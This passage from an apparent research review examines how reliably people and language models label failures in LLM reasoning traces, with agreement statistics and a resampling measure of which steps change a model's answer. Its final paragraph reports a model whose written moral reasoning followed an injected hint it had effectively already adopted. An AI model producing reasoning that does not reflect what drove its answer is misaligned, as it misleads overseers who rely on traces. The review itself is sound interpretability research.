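Other studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to one judge. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people agreed closely when classifying failures (κ = 0.906), but people hand-checked only 300 of the 30,000 outputs that a language model had labelled. When a second model labelled a separate sample of 600, the two models agreed on 71.3%. They agreed on 90.3% of the outputs with no failure and on 38.8% of those in which the model being tested had accepted a false premise. They never agreed on early mistakes that spread unnoticed, which resemble Beesetty's drift. That last category was rare, but the pattern is plausible because the models did best where the failure leaves an obvious mark in the text.

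In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,821 recorded attempts by AI agents at six tasks, including text adventure games and online shopping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each marked the steps where an agent failed and named the kind of failure. Their agreement on the kind of failure (κ) ranged from 0.230 to 0.641 depending on the task. These figures overstate their overall agreement, because they cover only failures that both models found in roughly the same steps and considered serious. A human expert settled the disagreements.

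Correct labels seem to matter in practice. Huang and colleagues tested whether agents would avoid a mistake after seeing a record of a similar one. For single-step mistakes, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of tests when their model had found the failure and diagnosed it correctly, and in 37.3% of the other tests. The published figures imply a rate of only about 21% when the model had found the right steps but misdiagnosed the failure. A wrong diagnosis may therefore be worse than none, although these figures pool six quite different tasks.

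People can raise their agreement by discussing cases first. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled maps of which words in a prompt pushed a model toward a wrong word over a better one. Two annotators decided whether the model had given too little weight to relevant words, too much to irrelevant ones, or both. They initially agreed on 38.9% of failures to follow instructions, 40% of mathematics failures and 58.3% of programming failures. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 83.3% of programming failures. The samples are tiny, with 12 programming failures before the discussion and 24 after, so the improvement could be slight or very large.

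Tan and colleagues labelled a calculation of what had influenced the model instead of its written explanation, but this worked for only some failures. They could find a suitable pair of words to compare in 17% to 41% of cases, depending on the test, and many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained.

### Whether the trace shows what produced the answer

Even labels that everyone agrees on describe only the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace changed the answer a model was likely to reach. They stopped the trace just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. They did the same just after the step. The step's importance is

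A = Q − V

where V is the share of matching answers before the step and Q is the share after it.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, nothing changed. The second time, it found a sign error, and the probability of the final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. Anyone labelling the text would call both passages self-checking.

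Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. In the traces of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only about 2% of steps qualified. They tested whether other language models could identify these steps by reading the traces. The best model not trained for the task scored far below the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Trained models did much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest in these traces, 55% to 60% were consequential, which was about the highest share possible given the noise. On traces that ended in a right answer, the share was 8% to 16%.

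Part of the reason may be that a wrong answer often first appears in the last step, so the error's location is easy to guess. Still, the result suggests that reading a trace is more useful for finding where a model went wrong than for finding what made it succeed. That counts against labelling only successful runs, as Xu and colleagues did.

The other 98% of steps may still have contributed to the answers. Suppose a model always answers the question about the Volga and the Danube by looking up both lengths and comparing them. Its chance of reaching the right answer is 100% both before and after the comparison, so the comparison has an importance of zero, although the model may well depend on it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and give a similar example from logic. Their measure identifies the steps that made a difference when the outcome was uncertain, so it is of little use for problems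 that a model solves every time.

There is some evidence that step labels correspond to something inside the model. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* used a model's internal activity to identify which of the eight operations it was writing out, most successfully in the middle layers of the network. This worked less well at the layer that represents the bare words, so the labels probably reflect more than vocabulary. But the model's internal activity would also differ between writing a comparison and writing a calculation if it had already settled on its answer and was only writing out a justification.

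Du and colleagues seem to have found a case of this. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, and added a hint that pointed away from the view most people held. The share of answers that matched the hint rose from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. A labeller could still find steps in the hinted traces that weigh the person's reasons and the harm done, and would tag them as moral reasoning, although the hint had all but fixed the answer before the model wrote them.
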